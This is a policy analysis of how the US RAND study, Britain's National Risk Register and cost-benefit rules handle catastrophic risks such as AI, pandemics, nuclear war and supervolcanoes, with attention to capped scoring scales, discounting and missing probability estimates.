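| Severe pandemics | No figure | Strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase; little on laboratory accidents or engineered germs | Increasing |
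| Supervolcanoes | 0.0067 per cent a year, or about once in 15,000 years | Clear evidence that such eruptions happen, with gaps on timing and global effects | Constant |

The table suggests that the two natural hazards are stable or shrinking while the four that depend on human activity are growing, which fits Beckstead and Ord's reason for concentrating on technology. It also shows that the evidence is weakest for AI and engineered pandemics, the main focus of the proposal.

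Willis and colleagues made five recommendations to the United States and other countries:

1. Use comprehensive risk assessments in managing these risks.
2. Expand federally funded research and coordinate it across agencies.
3. Write plans and strategies for the risks that have adequate evidence behind them.
4. Expand international dialogue and collaboration.
5. Adapt planning to uncertainties that no research will resolve, for example by testing strategies against many different scenarios.

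These recommendations are sensible but general, and they specify no lead agency, budget or date. Under the third and fifth, small asteroids and the regional effects of eruptions would get ordinary emergency plans, while AI and deliberate pandemics would get research, scenarios and exercises, which a government can more easily postpone. The study lists no response or recovery measures for AI, because the possible disasters are too uncertain. It does list preventive options, including a pause in AI development until safety protocols exist.

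### Why RAND did not centre on probabilities

The Act required estimates of likelihood, and RAND supplied only some of them. The missing figures for AI and pandemics arguably fall within the exception for estimates that are not feasible or credible. RAND also omitted the cumulative 30-year estimate, which has no such exception. Willis and colleagues do not include it in their list of tasks taken from the Act. The legal duty was the Secretary's, not RAND's, but no other public document is known to contain the estimate.

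The researchers gave two reasons for not making probabilities their main product. The first was that the evidence is too thin for many of the hazards. AI has no precedent, supervolcanoes have only distant ones, and scientists poorly understand the processes behind extreme climate change. Researchers often fill such gaps by structured elicitation, in which specialists follow a set procedure to give probabilities for a carefully defined event. Willis and colleagues thought this would probably fall short for very new or poorly understood risks, and that they would have low confidence in an estimate from any source for the foreseeable future. The second reason was that they had low confidence in current understanding of how a catastrophe would lead to the collapse of civilisation or to extinction.

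Their other reason was that analysts multiply probability by consequence mainly to rank risks, and the researchers thought a ranking by probability would hide more than it revealed. The six hazards arise from very different processes, and the evidence about them differs just as much. The researchers instead described each hazard as a chain of events, from cause to consequence. This shows which links scientists understand and where a government could intervene.

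A rough calculation from the assessment's own figures supports the decision not to give a single official figure, which would have looked much more reliable than it was. If the chance of nuclear war is the same every year, an 80 per cent chance over a century means about 38 per cent over 30 years. The chance over 30 years is about 0.2 per cent for a supereruption and about 1 in 330,000 for a 3,000-metre asteroid or comet. The chance of at least one of these events is therefore between 0.2 and about 38 per cent, and almost the whole range comes from disagreement about nuclear war. These are only the chances that the events happen, and a small nuclear war might not be a global catastrophe. Including AI and engineered pandemics would require two more guesses.

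There is still a good case for asking experts. The Act called for "expert estimates", which are judgements, and nobody could have expected measured frequencies of human extinction. Wide disagreement among the experts would itself be useful information. The nuclear entry in RAND's table gives a very wide range, but readers learn more from it than from the blank entry for AI. Congress also has to judge likelihoods when it divides money between hazards. If it pays for asteroid telescopes but not laboratory safety, it has in effect compared the two dangers, perhaps without noticing. And if specialists answered the same questions in each report, later readers could see whether opinion had changed. RAND says that the overall risk is increasing but gives no starting level to compare with later assessments.

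The survey of extinction specialists that Coleman and colleagues cite shows that such estimates can be collected. It is unclear how accurate its median of 6 per cent is. People who study extinction for a living may be unusually worried about it, and if extinction happened, nobody would be left to check the forecasts against it. Elicitation could therefore have shown Congress what experts believed and how far they disagreed, but not who was right.

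RAND gives convincing reasons not to rank the hazards by a single number, but they are less convincing as reasons not to print a range of estimates beside the other findings, with a warning about the estimates' quality. The researchers also defended their approach by saying that people naturally think about risks as events, not probabilities. But that habit can lead people to ignore how likely an event is, which Cass Sunstein calls probability neglect. A report that describes six disasters vividly and gives no odds for some of them could make the problem worse.

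A member of Congress who read the study would learn a good deal about what causes each hazard, how strong the evidence is and which measures might help, but not whether AI is a hundred times more or less likely than a supervolcano to cause a global catastrophe. That is a serious gap for someone deciding on a budget, though an estimate based on weak evidence would only partly fill it.

### Pielke's reading

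In *Global Existential Risks*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. (2024) sorted the six hazards in RAND's study by the Act's definitions and stressed that RAND did not identify climate change as an existential risk. He quoted RAND's finding that the effects of climate change, though potentially devastating to a region, might not amount to a global catastrophe. He also quoted a test for a catastrophic health risk: the death of a quarter of the population, or about two billion people worldwide. RAND found no published study suggesting that climate change could cause a single event on that scale, and said that even a century of accumulated deaths would not reach it. Pielke concluded that climate change still needs policies to limit it and adapt to it, but that concern about it should not overshadow the real existential risks.

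Pielke is right about extinction, which is all that the Act means by existential risk. His reading is less reliable on global catastrophe. The two-billion test came from one earlier report and counts only deaths, while Willis and colleagues also considered damage to ecosystems, societies and human capability. They put the chance of warming above 4°C at less than 1 per cent but said it could be catastrophic. They also grouped extreme climate change with AI and deliberate pandemics as risks that call for planning under deep uncertainty, where experts cannot defend any particular probability. A chance of just under 1 per cent would be several times RAND's figure for a supereruption over 30 years, although the two figures cover different periods and very different events.

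### What happened afterwards

Pielke described the study as Homeland Security's own assessment. According to its preface, however, the results do not necessarily reflect the department's official opinion, and the analysis is meant to inform FEMA's response to the Act. The study is therefore an input to the report that Congress ordered, but may not be the report itself.

There is no known public record of the Secretary reporting to the four committees, of an annex being added to any of the emergency plans, or of an exercise to test such an annex. The officials may still have done the work, because the Act lets them report privately. It also sets no deadline for the annex, so they cannot have missed one. The Senate's requirement for an unclassified report would have made compliance much easier to check.

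FEMA was under strain even before the study came out. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026) describes how Congress and presidents kept giving FEMA more duties while it had staffing problems. In 2023, the year the first report was due, FEMA assisted with 84 federally declared emergencies and major disasters.

In January 2025, on the fourth day of his second term, President Trump set up a council to review all of FEMA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act of 2025* (2026). The Congressional Research Service also reports that he dismissed every member of FEMA's National Advisory Council at about the same time. Scientific American reported that the administration fired at least 200 FEMA staff in early 2025. At the review council's first public meeting, Kristi Noem,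 who as Secretary of Homeland Security was then legally responsible for the assessment, repeated the President's call to eliminate FEMA "as it exists today". The council did not approve its final report until May 2026.

How all this has affected the Act's work is unknown. It cannot have caused any failure to report by December 2023, because that deadline passed thirteen months before Trump returned to office. It is more likely to have delayed the annexes and the exercise, which need FEMA's planners. In September 2025 a House committee voted 57 to 3 for a bill to make FEMA independent of Homeland Security. If it passes, the two officials who must coordinate the assessment will head separate agencies.

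Congress and its auditors have examined FEMA closely during this period, but apparently not its work under the Act. In February 2025, GAO, the congressional audit office, added federal disaster assistance to its list of high-risk government activities. GAO has also reviewed FEMA's National Risk Index, which uses past disaster losses, social vulnerability and community resilience to score risk, and made three recommendations for improving it. GAO could presumably review the extinction assessment in the same way, but no such review is known.

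The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, one of the four committees that should receive the report, held a hearing on FEMA in July 2026. Fugate (2026), who ran the agency under President Obama, testified there about the bill and how it would put a price on disaster risk. The Act provides for no audit and no penalty for a late report, so enforcement depends on one of the four committees asking for the report.

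## Britain: the national risk register and what its scales leave out

The British government assesses national emergencies far more often than the American law requires. It does so as a matter of policy; no statute requires it to, and ministers could stop without asking Parliament. The government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment of the most serious risks to the country and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July and contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, ranging from pandemics and power cuts to animal disease. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 does impose a duty to assess risk, but mainly on local bodies such as councils, police forces and fire services.

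Human extinction is not on the register, partly because the register exists to help people plan for emergencies and partly because of how officials choose and score the risks.

### How officials score a risk

A department or agency owns each risk and judges how likely it is and how much harm it would do. The owner starts by choosing a reasonable worst-case scenario. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of a risk, "after excluding highly unlikely extremes". The scenario for river flooding is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. The scenario for a pandemic is an unknown germ that causes illness in up to half the population.

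The owner then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats can change much faster. For accidents and natural hazards, officials use data, models and expert analysis. For malicious acts, according to the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025), analysts weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets. In both cases, officials convert the resulting percentage into a score from 1 to 5.

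Impact also gets a score from 1 to 5. Officials consider seven kinds of harm: to human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. In the 2025 edition they scored each kind separately and combined the results. According to the 2026 guide, the most severe consequences drive the overall score.

The likelihood bands and impact labels below come from the 2026 guide. It describes the top impact band only as large numbers of casualties and deaths and high economic costs, so the figures for deaths and costs come from the 2025 edition. Likelihood and impact are independent, so a risk can score 1 on one scale and 5 on the other.

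| Score | Likelihood within the period | Impact | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Finally, officials plot each risk's likelihood and impact scores on a grid so that planners can compare, for example, a heatwave with a cyberattack. Experts from government, industry, charities and universities review the assessments.

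Some details of the method matter for extreme risks. In 2025 the government said it scored mainly the effects within Britain, even when the event happened abroad. It also grouped some sensitive risks together and plotted each group at the average of its members' scores, so the worst risk in a group looked milder than it was. Officials show uncertainty about a risk as lines extending from its dot on the grid. That works for a flood, but a line covering the range of estimates RAND found for nuclear war would cross the entire grid.

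### What the capped scale hides

The highest score on the 2025 scale for deaths is 5. A disaster that killed 1,001 people in Britain would score 5, and so would one that killed 60 million of the country's roughly 69 million inhabitants, about 60,000 times as many.

The upper limits of the four lower bands for deaths are 8, 40, 200 and 1,000, each five times the one before. If the pattern continued, the fifth band would end at 5,000 deaths and the sixth at 25,000, and an eleventh would be needed to include the whole population. The present top band therefore covers a range that would otherwise be divided into seven.

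The likelihood scale has a similar problem at the bottom, where the lowest band covers everything below 0.2 per cent. RAND's figures imply that, in the next five years, there is about a 1 in 3,000 chance of a supervolcano erupting somewhere and about a 1 in 2 million chance of a 3,000-metre asteroid or comet hitting the Earth. Both would score 1, though the eruption is nearly 700 times as likely.

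Together, the two limits can put risks in the wrong order. The events in this table are invented, and expected loss is the probability multiplied by the number of deaths.

| | Event A | Event B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within five years | 2% | 0.1% |
| Deaths in Britain | 1,500 | 50 million |
| Likelihood score | 3 | 1 |
| Score for deaths | 5 | 5 |
| Expected loss | 30 deaths | 50,000 deaths |

Event B's expected loss is more than 1,600 times as large as event A's, even without counting the future generations who would never be born. Yet A looks more urgent on the grid, because it has the same impact score as B and a likelihood two bands higher.

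The short assessment periods also make some serious risks look remote. A 0.2 per cent chance every five years adds up to about 4 per cent over a century. Officials assess malicious acts over two years, and a 0.2 per cent chance in each of those periods adds up to more than 9 per cent over a century. An attack with a chance that high of ending civilisation this century could therefore still fall within the lowest band. These sums assume that the chance stays the same, which it probably won't for a new technology. A five-year assessment also misses a danger that is likely to appear only in the sixth year.

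Adding higher bands would not solve the problem by itself, because officials discard the highly unlikely extremes before they score anything. If half of Britain fell ill in the pandemic scenario, the disease would need to kill only about 1 in 34,500 patients to reach the top band for deaths. A disease that killed one patient in a hundred would cause about 345,000 deaths, and one that killed a third would cause more than 11 million. A longer scale would separate these two outcomes only if the risk's owner assessed both, and the owner might leave out the second as too unlikely.

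Assumptions within a scenario can have the same effect. Progress' *Home Defence*, an article by a critic of the government's preparations, points out that the 2023 register's scenario for a conventional attack on Britain assumed that the enemy would not deliberately target population centres. This kept the scenario plausible by leaving out the outcome that would kill the most people. The government dropped the assumption from the 2026 edition, after Russia's attacks on Ukrainian civilians.

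### The coronavirus that was supposed to kill 100 people

The covid pandemic was the British system's most severe test, and the capped scale was not why it failed. Planners had long treated a pandemic as one of the gravest risks to the country, and for a decade the government had ranked it in the highest tier of security risks. But they had influenza in mind. The 2017 register had a separate, much smaller scenario for other new infectious diseases, with up to 100 deaths.

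In a House of Lords (2023) debate on 12 January, the opening speaker compared the planning figure of 100 deaths with the 211,000 that had followed. The toll was more than 2,000 times the planning figure, which would score 3 on the 2025 scale. The speaker also recalled Roger Hargreaves, the director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, saying that governments around the world regarded the British assessment as a gold standard.

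The figure of 100 came from a scenario for a contained outbreak, not a forecast of the next pandemic. The planners wrongly assumed that a new coronavirus would stay contained. In the 2025 register, the government partly defended the focus on influenza. It argued that any new airborne germ is likely to resemble influenza in how fast it spreads and how few countermeasures are immediately available, so a plan for one should largely serve for the other. This is reasonable up to a point, since hospitals need beds and staff in either case. But a plan built around one disease may neglect measures that matter more for another, and Britain was not ready for the coronavirus despite its broad similarity to influenza.

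Covid also shows that a high score may achieve little. Britain had repeatedly assessed the danger of a pandemic and ranked it near the top of the register, but ministers had no duty to act on these assessments. A more accurate score for coronaviruses might have changed the plans, but they would not have had to act on that either.

### What the Lords and the Covid Inquiry found

The House of Lords appointed a committee on risk assessment in October 2020, in the first year of the pandemic. Its members included Lord Rees, the astronomer who helped found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The committee heard 85 witnesses, took evidence on subjects including AI and biosecurity, and read a restricted version of the classified assessment.

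The House of Lords report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) concluded that the government's risk assessment was not rigorous enough to justify the confidence people placed in it. The committee found a "bias against low likelihood-high impact risks", a class that includes nearly every existential risk. It also found that the process could not deal with long-term risks or with failures that spread from one system to another, as when a power cut stops the water supply. It warned that scoring risks by likelihood and impact could mislead and create false confidence about which ones should come first.

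The peers also objected to the government keeping information secret from the councils, volunteers and companies that would have to respond to an emergency. The committee suspected that fear of criticism was one of the reasons. It wanted a more dynamic assessment linked directly to preparation, and an annual audit of the plans. It also thought the Treasury's incentives wrongly discouraged spending on prevention.

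The committee mainly recommended general resilience, the capacity to cope with many kinds of shock, including unpredicted ones. This would have helped with covid, since stocks of equipment and well-informed local services are useful against almost any disease. It helps less with existential risk, where a country has to rely on prevention, which usually requires identifying the particular danger in advance.

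The official Covid-19 Inquiry, which can compel evidence, published its first report in July 2024. It concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, and blamed much of this on reliance on a single reasonable worst-case scenario. It recommended that officials assess a range of scenarios for each kind of risk, and that they consider long-term risks, how emergencies can combine, and how to prevent emergencies as well as cope with them.

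These recommendations would improve how extremes are treated more than a longer scale alone would. If officials had to consider several pandemics of differing severity, at least one might be far worse than covid. But the Inquiry was concerned with pandemics and other civil emergencies, and officials could still consider a range of scenarios without including any that comes close to killing most of the population.

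### What the government changed

The government accepted much of the criticism. In the foreword to the 2025 register, the responsible minister, Pat McFadden, wrote that covid and the Grenfell Tower fire had shown that the country was less prepared than it should have been. He described a new Cabinet committee on resilience, a national programme of exercises, and a review by outside experts of the classified assessments. Officials had also begun to use several scenarios for a risk where one was not enough, and to revise their assessments when the evidence changed instead of waiting for the next full edition.

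This flexibility is an advantage over the ten-year American cycle, especially for AI, because British officials can revise a score within months. Britain keeps its assessments up to date, which Congress gave nobody a reason to do. But Congress asked about extinction over 30 years, while Britain considers a much smaller range of harm over no more than five.

The government calls long-term risks chronic, meaning continuous challenges that gradually wear down the economy, security or way of life. Officials took them out of the classified assessment in 2022, so the 2023 register omitted them too. The change drew some criticism, and Civil Service World's *Climate change dropped from government risk register* led with the best-known example, climate change, though it had its own statute. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) explains that chronic risks call for changes in policy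 more than for an emergency response, and that officials were designing a separate process for them.

The UK government published its *Chronic risks analysis*, its first dedicated assessment of medium- and long-term risks, on 8 July 2025. It covers 26 risks in seven themes: security, technology and cybersecurity, geopolitics, the environment, society, biosecurity, and the economy. The risks include AI, climate change, antibiotic resistance and the expansion of engineering biology, which is closely related to synthetic biology.

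The government decided that probability and impact scores worked poorly for chronic risks, because these risks are lasting and affect whole systems. Its analysts instead explore possible futures and the connections between problems, so that policymakers can see how a trend might affect their work. This avoids the capped scale, and officials do not have to invent a probability for something they cannot estimate. But it gives ministers no official indication of whether AI might eliminate some jobs or kill the whole population.

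Chronic risks have a separate list, but they still figure in the main assessment. Whenever officials update the classified assessment or the public register, each risk owner must show how chronic risks, including AI, could affect the emergency it is responsible for. A department responsible for cyberattacks, for example, has to consider whether AI makes them easier. Departments therefore have a regular opportunity to raise chronic risks even when no minister has asked about them.

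The 2026 register added seven risks, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), including interference in the democratic process, new kinds of cyberattack, attacks on data centres and similar infrastructure, attacks on the water supply, and a "digital resilience failure" modelled on the worldwide computer outage of July 2024. The government removed disruption to Russian gas supplies from the register because Britain now depends on them less.

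Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* noted that a few of the new scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties. However, most of the additions follow past events, such as the 2024 outage and reported attacks on water companies. The government also raised its impact score for a water supply failure to 5 after further analysis.

### Where AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war appear

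Neither the 89 risks in the 2025 edition nor the 2026 additions include an AI system escaping human control. The government treats AI as a chronic risk and as something that worsens other risks. The 2026 guide gives the example of cyberattacks, which AI can make faster, more efficient and less dependent on the attacker's skill.

This leaves a gap between the two lists. The register covers sudden events that need an emergency response, and the chronic analysis covers gradual ones. An AI system might gain dangerous abilities over several years and then cause a catastrophe within days, so the risk has some features of both. It would also be hard to score, because the method for attacks starts from the intentions of a human enemy, and the method for accidents relies on data and models that hardly exist for this risk. These are good reasons to assess it in some other way, but they do not justify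 leaving it out of both lists.

The register rates the impact of a pandemic as catastrophic and its likelihood as 5 to 25 per cent, one of the highest combinations of scores in the register. The guide uses the World Health Organization's term "disease X" for an unknown germ that might cause one. An engineered germ would fit that description, since planners would not know it in advance, but the register has no separate scenario for an engineered pandemic. The nearest entries are for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, which the government groups into three sizes without publishing the details.

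The 2025 register had a separate entry for the accidental release of a dangerous pathogen from a laboratory, with an impact score of 2 (limited) and a likelihood below 0.2 per cent over five years. For deaths alone, a score of 2 would mean between 9 and 40. Officials may well be right that most escapes would infect only a few people, but one that started a pandemic could kill as many as any natural disease, and planners who looked up laboratory accidents would see only the mild version. This omission matters because preventing an engineered pandemic depends largely on laboratories and their regulators, even though hospitals would respond to it in much the same way as to a natural one.

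Nuclear war appears as "nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies". The 2026 guide lists it among the country's most significant risks, with an impact score of 4 and a likelihood of 1 to 5 per cent. In 2025 the likelihood was one band higher. Even at the bottom of the 2026 band, a 1 per cent chance every five years comes to about 18 per cent over a century. If officials assessed that 1 per cent over two years instead, the total would be nearly 40 per cent.

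Its impact score is lower than the 5 given to a national power cut or a failure of the water supply. Officials may have a small exchange of weapons in mind, and their emphasis on effects within Britain explains some of the difference. A war between two distant countries would not destroy British homes or power stations, but even a regional war could cause famine around the world. An assessment that counts mainly domestic harm gives little weight to most of the resulting deaths.

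The public register does not include a nuclear war involving Britain or its allies. The government says that it does not publish or individually list some highly sensitive subjects, so the classified assessment may include such a war, as well as an engineered pandemic or an AI catastrophe. Secrecy is easier to defend for these risks than for floods, since a detailed scenario might help an attacker or reveal a military weakness. But it prevents Parliament and the public from checking whether anyone has considered the worst cases.

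### The case for leaving the extremes out

The Cabinet Office calls the register a planning tool for professionals, not a prediction, and the government does not present it as a complete account of what could go wrong. It is meant for people such as emergency planners, business managers and charity workers, who need to know how many patients, evacuees or days without power to plan for. A reasonable worst case gives them a demanding but manageable target. A county council could do very little with a register in which every scenario killed most of the population.

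The register works best in local planning. England has 38 Local Resilience Forums, partnerships of emergency services, councils and health providers, and each draws up a register for its own area. Cumbria's priorities include fuel deliveries to rural communities, while Lincolnshire prepares for North Sea surges. These forums can hold an exercise, find what went wrong and correct it, but they cannot make an AI company test its models or persuade two foreign powers to reduce their arsenals.

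Officials also plan for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties, contaminated ground and the loss of essential services. The risks in the register are a sample representing these consequences, so the country may have plans for the effects of a cause that the register omits. Stockpiles and specialist teams would be useful after an engineered pandemic, even though no scenario mentions one. This reasoning is strong for events of a familiar size but weaker as the number of deaths rises, because emergency plans normally assume that unaffected regions can send help and that the national government still functions.

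A speculative danger with millions of possible deaths could also dominate the ranking, and planners might then neglect emergencies they could do something about. Floods and heatwaves kill people regularly, and there is much better evidence for their likelihoods than for any estimate about AI. Ranking by expected loss is especially prone to this problem, because a guess that is wrong by a factor of a hundred changes the expected loss by the same factor.

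These arguments justify a register of ordinary emergencies, but they do not show that central government can do without an assessment of extreme ones. Ministers can regulate laboratories, fund research and negotiate with other states, so they can use information that would not help a fire service. They also use the register's scores to decide which risks deserve attention, which is why the Lords worried about false confidence. A separate assessment of extreme risks could help ministers without making the register less useful to local planners, provided that somebody in government was responsible for acting on it.

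### The second Lords report

In November 2026 another House of Lords committee published *Are we ready?*, which found the government apparently complacent and the country underprepared for emergencies. Its main concern was the "polycrisis", in which several emergencies happen together or set one another off. It found that most existing plans deal with emergencies one at a time. Peers had made much the same complaint in 2021 about risks that spread between systems.

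The committee was most concerned about hostile states, cyberattacks and fragile supply chains. It was shocked to learn that Britain's last antibiotics factory had closed in 2025 and that the country imported 80 per cent of the active ingredient for penicillin from China. This is relevant to larger catastrophes because a country that cannot make antibiotics would suffer more in any severe epidemic. The report also quotes the head of MI5, the domestic security service, who said that AI was "supercharging" risks ranging from cyberattacks to the development of biological weapons. In that account, AI is dangerous because of what people might do with it.

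The House of Lords committee proposed a Cabinet minister responsible solely for resilience, supported by a senior official, and a yearly statement to Parliament by the Prime Minister instead of the less senior minister who gives it now. These changes would help address the lack of clear responsibility, and having to make the statement would give the Prime Minister more reason to ask what the assessment had left out. In the UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), the committee also asked for a single national strategy with measurable objectives.

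Some of the proposals would create legal duties. Local Resilience Forums would gain a statutory basis and steady funding, and companies and public services would have to regularly test how they would cope with a crisis. The government had already begun consulting on the Civil Contingencies Act in July, though it considered the Act broadly fit for purpose. According to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Warns UK Is Underprepared for Cyber Attacks and Major Crises*, the Cabinet Office promised to review the recommendations and pointed to measures already under way, including a campaign encouraging households to store food and water. None of the committee's main recommendations would require ministers to assess the risk of human extinction.

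## Cost-benefit rules and the price of a small chance of catastrophe

Governments commonly use cost-benefit analysis to evaluate regulations and public programmes, comparing the cost of a measure with the monetary value of the harm it would prevent. This method should suit rare catastrophes better than a risk register, which puts all death tolls above a certain level in the same top band. But agencies have hardly ever used it for them. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, reported that no public American assessment had tried to calculate the value of mitigating pandemics, preventing bioterrorism or regulating hostile AI.

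### How a regulator weighs a rule

The same executive order has required American agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993, as Robinson notes. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the President's executive office, supervises the work. According to the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), OMB expects an analysis to state why the action is needed, examine the alternatives, and evaluate the benefits and costs of each.

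To compare deaths with dollars, analysts use the value of a statistical life. Suppose that 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent, on average, one death, so the value of a statistical life would be $11.8 million. The US Department of Transportation used this as its main figure for 2021. Analysts derive such figures from surveys or from the extra wages that people demand for dangerous jobs.

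Analysts value an uncertain harm at its expected loss, and they discount future harms. The White House's *Valuing the Future* (2024) gives two reasons for discounting. People expect to be richer later, so a benefit is worth more to them now, and money a government spends today could have earned a return elsewhere. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, $1,000 due in a year is worth $971 today, and $1,000 due in a century is worth $52.

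### Where a rare catastrophe drops out

Cost-benefit analysis can miss the risk of a catastrophe at several points. Agencies analyse the rules they propose, so if no agency proposes a rule on engineered viruses, nobody calculates what one would be worth. An agency that does propose one needs a probability, but has no past cases to base it on. It may then describe the benefit in words, which counts for little beside a cost in dollars. Phillips-Robins notes that the Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies round small and uncertain risks of disaster down to zero.

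Discounting then shrinks any remaining benefit that lies far enough in the future. The expectation that people will be richer is a poor reason to discount the benefit of preventing a catastrophe that would make them poorer. The Cato Institute's *How Should We Value the Future?* calls the weight given to future generations a purely ethical choice. It finds steep discounting for the mere passage of time hard to defend, but also questions how much people today should sacrifice for descendants who will probably be wealthier.

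Cost-benefit analyses usually leave out benefits to foreigners too, so an American rule that prevented a worldwide plague would be credited with only about one in 25 of the lives it saved. People who have not been born cannot say what they would pay to avoid a risk. An analysis can include the deaths of those who will exist anyway, but it leaves out people who would never exist because humanity had died out.

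### The 2014 estimate, step by step

The Future of Humanity Institute calculated its figure of $200 billion a year from the present value of all future world output. World output was then $70 trillion a year. If output never grows, its present value is one year's output divided by the discount rate. At 3 per cent, that is $70 trillion ÷ 0.03, or about $2,333 trillion, which the brief gave as over $2,000 trillion.

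The brief took a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over a century and spread it evenly, at 0.1 per cent a year. It assumed that the catastrophe would destroy a tenth of the value of civilisation, or about $200 trillion. The expected loss is 0.1 per cent of that, or $200 billion a year ($233 billion without rounding).

The table repeats the calculation at other discount rates. For comparison, the last column gives the present value of a single loss of $1 trillion a hundred years from now.

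| Discount rate | Value of all future output | Expected loss per year | $1 trillion lost in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $3,500 trillion | $350 billion | $138 billion |
| 3% | $2,333 trillion | $233 billion | $52 billion |
| 7% | $1,000 trillion | $100 billion | $1.2 billion |

Raising the discount rate from 2 to 7 per cent divides the brief's result by 3.5 but divides the value of the distant loss by about 120. The brief's result is less sensitive to the rate because it concerns a catastrophe that might happen this year, with much of the output lost in the next few decades. Discounting is therefore a weaker excuse for ignoring nuclear war or an engineered plague than for ignoring harms that cannot arise until the next century.

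The other assumptions matter more. Assuming a 1 per cent chance over the century would give $20 billion a year at the brief's rounding, while assuming the loss of everything rather than a tenth would give $2 trillion. Growth also raises the result. If output grew by 2 per cent a year for ever and the discount rate were 2 per cent, the value of the future would have no limit.

On the brief's assumptions, $200 billion a year is the most that removing the whole risk would be worth. A programme that removed one hundredth of the risk would be worth $2 billion a year, so it would fail the cost-benefit test if it cost $3 billion a year. The brief treats the $200 billion as a minimum because it leaves out risk aversion and everything about civilisation that has no price. But it does not estimate how far any particular measure would reduce the risk, and a regulator cannot do the analysis without that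 estimate.

### Counting only people alive today

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, give that estimate for a package of American policies. They argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people.

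The calculation starts from Ord's estimates for the next century: 10 per cent for an existential catastrophe caused by AI, 3 per cent for one caused by an engineered pandemic, and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 17 per cent, or about 1.85 per cent per decade. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, an American's chance of dying in one within a decade is about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

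The package includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new germs, arms-control work and research on AI safety. Shulman and Thornley put its cost at under $400 billion over ten years and assume that it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

1. A cut of 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
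2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only at the end of the decade, discounting at 7 per cent reduces it to $646 billion.

About 80 per cent of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive. The package therefore passes a cost-benefit test even under deliberately harsh assumptions. With a value of $11.8 million a life, a 3 per cent discount rate and a cut in risk of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley think more realistic, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

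The weakest input is the assumed 0.1 percentage point cut in risk, which Shulman and Thornley support with a thought experiment. They imagine a huge set of worlds that differ in everything people today are uncertain about, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one world in a thousand. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but the thought experiment only restates the assumption, and they offer no measurement of what any of the policies would achieve.

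Under their harsh assumptions, the package must cut the risk by 0.062 percentage points to break even. That is about a thirtieth of the risk they estimate, which seems attainable. But if the true risk is a tenth of their estimate, the package must remove about a third of it, which seems much less likely with vaccines and research grants.

The budget is also not proportional to the risks. Of the roughly $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise, about $300 billion is for biological threats and $10 billion each is for AI and nuclear war, although AI accounts for more than half of the total risk in their estimate. To pay for itself solely by reducing the risk from engineered pandemics, the biological spending would have to cut that risk, as Ord estimates it, by about 15 per cent.

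A different argument supports spending on the biological measures. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, only slightly more than the measures cost. This is the most secure part of the case for the spending because it relies on a disaster that has happened and needs no forecast of human extinction.

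Shulman and Thornley's result also depends on the size of the country. The government of a country with Britain's population would gain about $135 billion from the same reduction, at the same value per life, so it could not justify spending $400 billion alone. They accept that some measures are worthwhile only for a coalition that shares the cost.

### The American guidance and its reversal

In Circular A-4, OMB tells agencies how to do these analyses. The 2003 version set two discount rates. According to the American Action Forum, 3 per cent represented the rate at which society trades present for future consumption, and 7 per cent the average pre-tax return on private capital.

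In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget replaced that version with a new *Circular No. A-4* (2023). The new default discount rate was 2 per cent, up from 1.7 per cent in the April draft (Xie, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). The circular also dropped the 7 per cent rate and set rates for the distant future that fell in stages from 2 per cent to 1.1 per cent (Bergeson and Hutton).

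Uncertainty about future interest rates leads to lower discount rates for the distant future. If the right rate for the next century is equally likely to be 1 or 7 per cent, a dollar in 100 years is worth either 37 cents today or about a tenth of a cent. The average is 18.5 cents, which corresponds to a rate of 1.7 per cent, well below the midpoint of 4 per cent. Over longer periods, the equivalent rate moves closer to 1 per cent.

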